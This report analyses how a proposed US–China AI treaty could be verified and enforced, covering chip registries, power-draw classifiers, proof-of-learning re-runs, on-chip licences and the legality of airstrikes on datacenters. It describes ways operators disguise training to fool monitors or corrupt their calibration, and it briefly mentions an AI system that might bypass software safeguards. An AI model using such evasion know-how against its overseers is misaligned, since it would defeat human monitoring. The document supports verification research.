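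**Sales records.** Officials could compare declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Scher and colleagues point out that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that manufacturers report their production and sales to an international registry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes research that uses customs data to identify countries through which chips may be shipped to evade export controls.

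Sales records identify a chip's first buyer much more reliably than its current holder. Records of Megaspeed's purchases, for example, do not show where its chips are now. A foreign inspector would also have to trust records from chipmakers in the country under suspicion. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors check samples of the sales data. These checks could reveal careless errors but might miss a small, well-planned diversion.

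Power data could help find large datacenters, which use nearly the same amount of electricity day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 datacenters above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar power use, but inspectors could visit them, and Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter. Power data would not work for finding a site with 100 H100s, because millions of American businesses are large enough that they could use as much power. Utilities would also have to provide the data, and a government hiding chips could stop them.

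**Whistleblowers.** A small datacenter may look ordinary from outside, but the people who build, supply and run it know what it contains. The MIRI draft would protect informants and their families from retaliation, provide anonymous channels, override confidentiality agreements and offer asylum. Scher and colleagues note that nuclear safeguards include no comparable protection for whistleblowers. Their draft promises incentives but mentions payment only in its notes, as an option that governments might see as paying citizens to betray their country.

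Rewards could be especially useful for finding small clusters owned by companies or criminals. Employees of a secret state project would risk much more by speaking, and money might matter less to them than a safe way out of the country. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that national leaders publicly declare participation in such projects a serious offence, even for people following orders. It also proposes sting operations to catch people willing to rent chips to a secret project or work on one.

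*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblowers would likely remain useful even if developers split training among many small clusters, because a very dispersed project would probably need many accomplices. A single small site would have fewer accomplices, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that small facilities have fewer employees and leave less public information, so human sources also become less reliable as clusters shrink.

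**Challenge inspections.** Under Article X of the MIRI draft, a country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body. During those hours officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could do most of a 10²⁴ FLOP run in that time, but its owner would struggle to remove all the chips.

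Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. If it had 1,000 suspicious buildings, visiting them all would take 50 years, so inspectors would need good leads from other sources. The council would also have to agree unanimously to each inspection. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

**Intelligence.** Governments already have satellites, signals interception and informants, and the draft treaty would forbid Parties to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote sensing. The Coalition Technical Body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China, which would each make their own assessment. Other governments could share their intelligence, but the draft could not make an agency reveal a source it wanted to protect. There is some precedent for sharing, since governments gave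 the International Atomic Energy Agency information about undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea.

Combining these methods would considerably improve the odds of finding a site if they failed for unrelated reasons. If sales records, power data and whistleblowers each had a 60 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that all three would miss it would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 per cent. Unrelated failures might be a realistic assumption for a private company hiding chips from its own government. But a government running a secret project could withhold the records, control the utilities and intimidate the staff, so all three methods could fail together. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would verify each other's searches, although that is where the methods are most likely to fail together.

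## Checking what registered datacenters are used for

A datacenter on the register could still train a prohibited model. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would each have to convince the other that its declared chips were doing only permitted work. Neither would want to reveal its models' weights, its customers' data or its military secrets. Copying is a greater danger than in most inspections, because even a trillion weights fit on a single disk, and a rival that obtained them would have the whole model.

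*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, divides this task into separate checks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work ran as described, that it followed the rules, and that it accounts for all the chips' time. The last check is needed because accurate records of 90% of the work would not show what the other 10% was. An operator who wanted to cheat would exploit whichever of these checks was weakest.

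### Inspectors and cameras

Resident inspectors could start work as soon as the host government let them in. They could compare serial numbers with the register, trace the cables between servers, look for signs of tampering and make sure that no chips left the building. Tamper-proof cameras would cover the rooms and hours that the inspectors could not. These methods would show whether the hardware is what its owner declared, but not what it is computing, because a rack training a banned model looks the same as one answering customers' questions.

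Inspectors could also interview staff. Baker and colleagues consider interviews fairly simple to set up, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people lie.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, concludes that many of the ideal technical methods do not exist yet, but that more physical access can often make up for their absence. The MIRI draft takes this approach by giving inspectors continuous access to the chips at first, while the coalition develops tamper-resistant mechanisms that would allow fewer visits and a wider range of permitted uses.

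### Measuring power and network traffic

A chip's power use varies with its work. Each training step ends with an update to the weights, when the chip draws less power because it is mostly waiting for data from memory. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 930 five-second recordings made with a probe clamped around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. The recordings were used to build a classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples. It distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models left out of its examples.

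Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, which cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. When trained on the other disguises, the classifier caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. The fourth mixed inference with brief updates to a small set of extra weights, and the classifier caught it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 per cent.

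GPUs also have built-in counters for power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these once a second without measurably slowing the chip. They detected training with about 98 per cent accuracy overall but only 43 per cent against the best disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the owner controls the software that reads the counters and could replay old readings from permitted work. An inspector's own probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

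Inspectors cannot collect examples in advance of every way to disguise undeclared work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore describes a monitor that was trained only on declared work and raises an alarm at anything else. In a test on one H200 GPU, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

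That rate would be unmanageable in a large datacenter. If 100,000 chips each had a monitor that gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate is uncertain, because the test produced only one false alarm and the chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours. Inspectors could look for alarms on many chips at once, since a large training run would probably set them off together. But Kimpson tested only one small model on one chip, so nobody knows how well this would work.

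The owner could also sabotage the monitor while it was learning. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold was enough to hide the best-disguised training run. The sabotaged monitor still stayed silent during declared work, as a working one would. Inspectors would have to watch the owner make the recordings and later test the monitor with training that closely resembled permitted work.

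A single meter for a whole building would be much easier to install. In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs in five-minute observations. The best disguise hid the run in up to 73 per cent of such observations, but the method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way within a day. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the computation needed for training by 93 to 267 per cent. However, the power data were simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger the detector.

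#### How much work a power meter can miss

Power readings are less useful for measuring the amount of computation. The energy that an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. An owner can therefore declare ordinary work, run it unusually efficiently and spend the saved energy on something else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a limit on how much work this could hide. In simplified form, it is:

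hidden share of capacity = (h × (e₁ − e₂) + s) ÷ e₃

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, e₁ and e₂ are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly use, and e₃ is the least that a hidden one could use. The slack, s, covers uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, measured per operation of full capacity. Suppose declared work fills half the chip's capacity and uses between 1 and 1.4 units of energy per operation, while hidden work uses 0.8. If we ignore overheads, the hidden work could take up 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 25 per cent of capacity. It also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

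Using measurements from Nvidia A100s, Kimpson and colleagues put the upper limit on hidden work at 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. This limit is cautious, but they also found a schedule that hid at least 41 per cent. The limit fell to 5.9 per cent if inspectors could re-run the declared work under known conditions and the owner accepted several other restrictions.

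If 5.9 per cent of the work on 100,000 H100s were hidden, the hidden work could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days, and it would take more than five years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Power meters could therefore help to enforce a cap near today's frontier, but they are much too imprecise to enforce the MIRI limit on their own.

#### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing taps on every link between a datacenter and the outside world. This would make it harder to get a secretly trained model out of the building, though it would not directly stop the training. Taps between the chips could capture the numbers used in the computation. Baker and colleagues think that inspectors could retrofit some taps to existing chips, but that the strongest versions need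 redesigned hardware. Both governments would have to examine the taps closely, because a device that records a rival's network traffic would also work well for spying.

### Re-running a sample of the work

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a way to check how a model was trained by repeating parts of the training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs. The Chinchilla of the title is a DeepMind language model. His scheme has four steps:

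1. At random moments, a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, saves a copy of the weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It also records a hash, a short code that identifies the copy without revealing its contents.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, read the hashes and look for tampering.
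4. The owner provides a transcript for each hash, and the two sides re-run parts of it to check that it produces those weights.

If the transcript is genuine, inspectors can use it to check whether the run broke the rules. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so they repeat only some segments.

Suppose that a share q of all segments contains undeclared work, and inspectors re-run n segments chosen at random. If a re-run always exposes a false record, their chance of catching at least one is:

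1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Share of segments with undeclared work | 30 re-runs | 300 re-runs | 3,000 re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 per cent | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1 per cent | 3% | 26% | 95% |

Inspectors must choose segments from all the time that the chips were running. If they chose from the owner's list of jobs, the owner could leave work off the list and every listed job could still pass. The method therefore needs trustworthy logs from the chips or measurements from outside them.

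At a site with 100,000 H100s, 1 per cent of the work is equivalent to that of 1,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching this in time, inspectors would have to re-run about 300 segments every 12 days. If a segment were one chip's work for an hour, they would repeat only 300 of the site's 28.8 million chip-hours. Segments involving many chips would take more computing to re-run.

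Making the re-runs reliable is harder. Small differences in how chips carry out arithmetic can keep a repeated run from matching the original exactly, so inspectors have to accept a close match. A cheat could try to fake a record that is close enough to pass. If such fakes passed half the time, 300 re-runs would have a 78 per cent chance of catching the hidden 1 per cent of work, and inspectors would need about 600 to get back to 95 per cent. Baker and colleagues list detecting these fakes as an unsolved problem.

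The two sides also need somewhere to do the re-runs, because the owner will not send its weights to a foreign government's computers and the inspectors cannot trust the owner's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest using small clusters that both sides guard.

#### How many inspectors it would take

Shavit also estimates the staff needed to examine the chips themselves. For a hidden run lasting a year, and a 90 per cent chance of catching it within 30 days of its end, his formula comes to roughly:

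inspections a year = 2.4 × all chips ÷ chips used in the hidden run

If there were ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use about 106 of them. Detecting such a run would take around 232,000 chip inspections a year. Shavit assumes that an inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, so the work would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

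A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use a tenth as many chips, so the MIRI limit would require about 2,300 inspectors. Shavit's guarantee also applies only to runs that reach at least twice the limit. Inspectors could catch smaller runs, or catch runs earlier, by lowering their sampling threshold, but this would further increase the number of inspections.

### Controls inside the chip

Inspectors could do much less work if chips ran only with a regulator's permission. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licensing system built into firmware. The regulator issues a digitally signed licence for a chip, and the owner has to apply for another when it expires. Petrie estimates that some existing chips could support this within a year. They would need to reject unauthorised firmware, prevent the owner from reinstalling an older version, and have secure memory that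 keeps its contents when the power is off.

A licence is useful because a regulator could make its renewal depend on a satisfactory inspection, though the licence alone does not show what a chip is doing. If a government expelled the inspectors, its chips would stop working as their licences ran out, unless its engineers could bypass the firmware.

Attackers might well defeat the chips' security. Shavit says that hardware experts generally expect an attacker with unlimited physical access to succeed, although this usually leaves damage that an inspector can find. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes firmware that can disable smuggled chips and report tampering, but does not claim that it would be perfectly secure. A chipmaker could also remove a restriction by mistake. Nvidia once used firmware and drivers to limit cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards, and in 2021 it accidentally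 released a driver that removed the limit from one of them.

More advanced security features could produce a trustworthy record of everything a chip does. Many chips already have secure boot, which checks their software when they start, and confidential computing, which shields data while the chip is processing it. Baker and colleagues think that such features could eventually leave less room for error than any other method. But the features would have to withstand attacks by a government, and owners might have to replace chips whose features couldn't.

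The United States and China would also have to trust the chips' designs. Most AI chips come from American companies, so Chinese officials could suspect that they contain hidden controls. American officials could suspect that a Chinese chipmaker had helped its government falsify the logs. Baker and colleagues want research into how to scan a finished chip and compare it with its published design. They also suggest that any mechanism that can switch chips off should require approval from several parties, so that one government could not disable another's AI.

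#### Throttling

A regulator might want to slow a chip down instead of stopping it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) studied four controls that restrict a chip's access to its own memory. In simulations of an A100, the most effective controls cut performance by up to 80 per cent. Shrinking a shared memory cache mainly slowed the processing of prompts, whereas adding delays to it mainly slowed the generation of answers. The controls would need little extra circuitry.

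Ma and colleagues designed these controls to restrain an AI system that might try to bypass its software safeguards. Under a treaty, the controls could let hospitals and businesses keep using some AI while inspectors investigated an alarm. But 10,000 chips cut by 80 per cent would still have the computing power of 2,000, which could exceed the MIRI limit within a week. The simulations covered inference rather than training, and nobody has built a chip with these controls.

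### Switching chips off

If inspectors cannot establish what some chips are doing, the MIRI draft requires the owner to switch them off and allow continuous checks that they stay off. This is the simplest method to verify, because inspectors can disconnect the power, seal the connections and point a camera at them. The IAEA has used seals and cameras at nuclear sites for decades.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort at a registered site. But the chips remain in the host country, and its government can break the inspectors' seals and turn them back on. North Korea broke the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear complex in December 2002, then expelled the agency's inspectors and restarted the reactor. Other governments had clear warning because the seals were broken, but the seals did not prevent the restart.

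### How ready the methods are

Koopmanschap and Barten compare which methods appear in the main assessments. These include Wasil and colleagues' *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), which examines ten methods, and a 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues.

| Method | Wasil and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
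| On-site inspectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tamper-proof cameras | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurements outside the chip | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verification built into the chip | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Re-running declared work | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expiring firmware licences | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kill switches | No | No | No | Yes |

A "no" does not mean that the researchers rejected a method. Baker and colleagues leave out licences and kill switches at least partly because they study how to detect violations rather than stop them. Wasil and colleagues recommend further work on tamper-proof hardware.

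All four assessments include on-site inspectors, and Baker and colleagues expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to need relatively little preparation. The technical methods will take longer to be ready. Petrie's estimate of a year covers a basic licence on suitable chips. Baker and colleagues think cheats will probably be able to get round both on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress. They identify plausible solutions to every problem they found, but many still need to be built and attacked in realistic tests. The 2026 experiments have begun this work for power measurement, mostly on single chips.

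The assessments also differ in the violations they cover. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At the speeds used to calculate the MIRI draft's cluster limit, 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft's training limit. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may be unable to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise, so their generally hopeful conclusions do not apply to a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

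Koopmanschap and Barten seem more confident about low limits, but mainly because they count shutting a site down as a success. An agreement could always prevent violations at a site by closing it. It is much less certain that inspectors could prevent them while the site keeps serving customers, and governments would probably care a great deal about the difference.

### Telling inference from reinforcement learning

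Developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, and often takes much more computing than updating the weights. A chip used for this training would draw power much like one serving customers, with occasional short updates. This pattern would resemble the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect.

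A developer could go further and generate the attempts at one datacenter while updating the weights at another. The first site would run only inference, so even a perfect classifier of power readings would detect no training there.

Inspectors could look for changes in the weights instead. An approved model's weights should stay the same, so hashes of them taken at random times should match those of the approved version. Shavit suggests checking inference this way. In reinforcement learning, the developer normally has to keep loading new weights so that the next attempts come from the improved model. For a model with a trillion 8-bit weights, each full update is a terabyte of data, which a network tap should detect easily. Small sets of extra weights would be harder to spot, and companies have legitimate reasons to load them, such as adapting a model to a customer's needs.

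Inspectors might also have to examine what the model was producing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests applying classifiers to all prompts, tool use and outputs to detect forbidden research. A similar system could look for thousands of attempts at the same problem, which few ordinary customers would request. These systems would have to process private conversations. Running them inside the datacenter and sending out only alarms would limit what inspectors learned, but a government that chose what the systems searched for could also use them for political surveillance.

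### Military datacenters and earlier inspections

Governments have accepted intrusive inspections when they received the same access in return. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They monitored what left the factories, not the production lines. Under the START treaties, Russia later let American inspectors examine randomly chosen missiles in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

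China was not a party to those treaties, but it has accepted inspections of its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention also lets members request an inspection of almost any suspicious site. The inspected country may cover equipment and log off computers to protect unrelated secrets. That works when inspectors are looking for chemicals, but AI inspectors would need to know what the computers are doing. No member requested an inspection of a suspicious site in the convention's first 25 years, so it is hard to predict how a government would respond to a request to inspect a sensitive military site.

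The nuclear precedent is weaker still for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, but it exempts the military programmes of the five recognised nuclear powers, including these two. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that the nuclear inspection system took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

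Nuclear inspectors treat an unexplained reading as an anomaly to investigate, not as proof of a violation. Kimpson recommends treating alarms from power monitors the same way, since an honest operator may have changed its workload or made a mistake.

Some methods would reveal relatively little about military work. Shavit suggests removing a server's storage and taking the chips to a neutral site, where inspectors could examine them without entering the datacenter. A power meter at the boundary would show whether the site's power use matched the pattern of a large training run. Inspectors could also check that servers were connected only by slow links, which would make large training runs inefficient but leave many kinds of inference possible.

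More precise checks would be difficult. Kimpson's monitor needs recordings of every kind of permitted work, made under the inspectors' supervision. He compares this to proposals for checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is proving that the template came from a real warhead. A military that wanted to keep its AI work secret could not let foreigners watch it make the recordings. Without those recordings, the monitor would raise an alarm whenever the secret work ran.

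Exempting a small number of military chips from inspection could be reasonable if the training limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, since 1,000 H100s would need about 32 years to reach it. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same chips could reach it in 12 days. A country that wanted the lower limit would have to accept foreign inspectors in its military datacenters or keep at most a few dozen uninspected military chips.

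## Responding to an unauthorised datacenter, up to the use of force

Inspectors and power meters can reveal a violation but not stop it. If an informant reports a hidden cluster, or a registered datacenter begins a prohibited training run, governments have to decide how sure they are that a violation has occurred and how to respond. Articles X to XII of the MIRI draft set out a sequence that begins with a question to the government concerned and can end with an airstrike.

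### From suspicion to action

Under Article XI, any Party can notify another of a concern, copying in the Executive Council and the head of the inspectorate. The other Party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues adapted this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and think even five may be too long. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the council can ask the inspectorate for more documents, hold closed technical sessions or order a challenge inspection.

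If the council finds a violation, it can tighten restrictions, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotaging a project with cyberattacks, seizing chips, and attacking hardware or buildings with military force. At a registered site, the inspectorate can act sooner and, according to MIRI, pause an approved training run if it finds something alarming.

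| Step | Who decides | Evidence required | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Any Party | A concern about possible non-compliance | Reply within five days |
| Challenge inspection | Executive Council, unanimously | "Credible information" | Access within 24 hours |
| Order to halt work or give up chips | Executive Council, unanimously | A finding of violation | None |
| Sanctions | Each Party, with or without a call from the council | A finding of violation, or "credible evidence" | None |
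| Sabotage, seizure or attack | Any Party, alone | "Credible evidence"; action must be necessary and proportionate | None |
| Review of the action | Executive Council, unanimously | Whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted | None |

Inspectors could enter a suspicious building only if the United States and China both agreed, but any Party could decide alone to destroy it. Scher and colleagues say no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They hope the deadlines are short enough that governments will wait for the council's ruling.

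The draft does not define "credible evidence". A related treaty text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, states that unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A government would therefore have to prove the breach but not anyone's intentions. This is practical because outsiders can estimate a cluster's size much more easily than they can learn its owner's plans. But it would also treat an unauthorised run the size of DeepSeek-V3's as an attempt at superintelligence, and only the requirement of proportionality would protect the developer from an attack.

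An explanation and an inspection could take six days even if the council made its decisions instantly. In that time, 10,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the draft's limit, and 100,000 could perform about 5 × 10²⁵, or 6 to 10 per cent of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Governments could accept this delay if they thought the danger began well beyond today's frontier.

Under Article XII, Parties are to try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before they use force, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Most large clusters could finish a prohibited run in days or weeks, and sanctions usually take much longer to work, so a government could claim this exception in almost every case.

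### Companies, cheating members and states outside the treaty

If a company runs an illegal cluster in a member state, that state's police and courts can deal with it. In the United States, a judge could issue a search warrant on probable cause, and agents could then seize the servers or cut the power. Prosecutors would need proof beyond reasonable doubt only to convict someone later. If the raid was a mistake, the company would lose some business and perhaps be entitled to compensation, but probably nobody would be killed.

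The draft requires each Party to prevent prohibited training on its territory and to punish people who do banned research. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might even extend the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. Article XII covers companies as well as states, so another Party could in theory attack the datacenter itself, though this would hardly be a last resort while the host government was willing to send its police.

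A member government that cheats controls its own police, so other members would have to use Article XI. The United States and China could together put great pressure on a smaller country. But if either of them were the violator, it could veto both the inspection and any finding against it, leaving the other with only its own intelligence, sanctions, withdrawal from the treaty, or an attack.

A state that never joined would not have to explain itself or admit inspectors. The council could still ask it for information, and members could spy on it and refuse to sell it chips. The companion treaty's notes explain why the proposers won't leave such states alone. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The notes compare the danger from even one superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange.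 But foreign governments would usually have the weakest evidence about a state outside the treaty, because they could not inspect its datacenters.

### The airstrike passage in TIME

In a March 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky argued that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other countries should fear "a shooting conflict between nations" less than a violation of the moratorium. They should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to say openly that they would accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

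Yudkowsky later clarified that his article meant a conventional strike, which he said governments should carry out even if the target country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He accepted the risk of nuclear retaliation. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* had reported that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that would not stop, but his article did not say that.

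AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* summarised Yudkowsky's view as "We may have to bomb rogue data centres". Yudkowsky objects to "bombing datacenters" as an invented quotation that leaves out the treaty and the governments enforcing it. AI Magazine's version was much closer to the original than VICE's, because it kept the word "rogue" and airstrikes normally involve bombs or missiles.

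He returned to the dispute in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay written after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He admits that law rests on force, but argues that lawful force comes from a few known sources and that people can predict it and avoid it by obeying the rules. He also argues that private violence could not stop AI, because if someone attacked one company or researcher, others would buy the same chips and continue the work. This second argument should persuade even people who think the danger would justify breaking the law.

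A reader commented on the essay that states can also use force capriciously, so state force should not be equated with predictable force. Other critics say that attacking a country that never signed a treaty does not enforce the treaty. Yudkowsky concedes that such a policy would be extraordinary.

Calling for an enforced law is not a call for violence in the usual sense, just as supporting taxes is not a call to shoot people who do not pay. But a foreign airstrike resembles ordinary law enforcement much less than an arrest does, because the people near the datacenter may have had no say in building it and no court would have heard the case. A government's decision to attack would not by itself make the attack lawful.

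### When international law permits force

The UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. The two main exceptions are self-defence and authorisation by the Security Council. A government can also consent to foreign military action on its own territory.

Parties to the MIRI draft treaty would agree not to treat Protective Actions as aggression and not to retaliate. A strike on a Party might still be unlawful, because the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties, and a government that objected to the strike could deny that its earlier signature counted as consent. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not create obligations for a state that has not accepted it. Such a state could claim a right to defend itself against a strike and ask its allies to help.

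Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, and that their scale and effects matter. An unfinished training run is very hard to describe as an armed attack, because it sends nothing across a border and injures nobody, and its owner may not intend any harm.

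Many governments accept that a state may also act first against an imminent attack. The classic test comes from a British raid in 1837 on the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 117 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a state would have time to deliberate before using force against it.

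The MIRI draft claims that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because of the scale and speed of the threat. It lets a Party act when someone "imminently intends" to begin prohibited work, but the law of self-defence requires the attack itself to be imminent. The Parties could declare that they read Article 51 of the UN Charter differently, but they could not amend the Charter by themselves.

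Some governments, including those of the United States and Britain, interpret imminence more broadly and ask whether a state is about to lose its last chance to prevent an attack. This interpretation is much more useful to the proposers, because if nobody could stop a finished superintelligence, the last chance would come before training ended. But to claim self-defence, a government would also have to show that the particular run was likely to produce one. That would be difficult if nobody can tell in advance which run will be dangerous, and the case for a low training limit depends on that claim. The argument for self-defence would be stronger if a run went far beyond the frontier and early versions of the model had already shown dangerous abilities.

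Yudkowsky cites Israel's destruction of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 as a precedent. Israel claimed self-defence, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Scher and colleagues add the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that governments sometimes attack weapons programmes, but they don't show that such attacks are legal. Scher and colleagues also cite sanctions against Iran and North Korea, which have a much firmer legal basis because the Security Council imposed them.

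The UN Security Council can authorise force against any threat to international peace, without waiting for an armed attack. Its binding decisions apply to every UN member, so it could act against a country that had never joined an AI treaty. Authorising force requires nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

A coalition led by the United States and China would include two of the five governments that can veto UN Security Council resolutions. The Council might well authorise the coalition to use force against a small country with no powerful ally. The coalition could not obtain authorisation against Russia unless Russia refrained from using its veto, and neither the United States nor China could obtain it against the other. The MIRI draft lists an appeal to the Council among the steps to try first, but it lets a Party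 attack without the Council's approval.

### Datacenters under the laws of war

A government with a lawful reason to use force still has to choose lawful targets. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that the law of armed conflict applies once one state engages in hostilities with another, and that it binds the aggressor and the victim equally. Attackers may target a building only if it is a military objective, which requires two things:

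- the building's nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action;
- destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances.

When it is unclear whether a datacenter is a military target, the prevailing view is that attackers must presume it is civilian. A cloud company's contract with an army does not make all its datacenters targets, because each site must itself serve military operations, now or in the future, to be one. Having trained an army's model in the past is not enough.

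If a datacenter serves both soldiers and civilians, the whole building can become a military objective. When judging whether an attack would do excessive harm, the International Committee of the Red Cross would count damage to the civilian servers inside, but the United States and Israel would not.

A secret military AI project would probably meet this test. A private company training a general-purpose model for commercial customers might not, however dangerous the model was, because the test concerns military action, not danger to the world. A speculative military benefit is insufficient, so a government could not meet the test just by arguing that an army would eventually use the model. The MIRI draft has a looser rule, under which Parties minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". A finished treaty should at least say that the laws of war still apply.

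#### The Gulf attacks of 2026

A government has already attacked commercial datacenters, though not to stop a training run. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates. A drone that hit nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Amazon updates reported in Capacity's *Data centres in the line of fire?* (2026). *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting such sites.

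*The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and said the sites supported American military and intelligence networks. No public evidence shows whether any army was using these datacenters. Iranian state television said the aim was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. An article in Just Security objects that an attacker has to establish that role before it strikes.

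The researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the target was very likely purely civilian and that the attack was therefore unlawful. Legal scholars cited by The Intercept (2026) hold that military use can make cloud infrastructure a lawful target. These views are compatible, because whether an attack is lawful depends on how each building was being used at the time.

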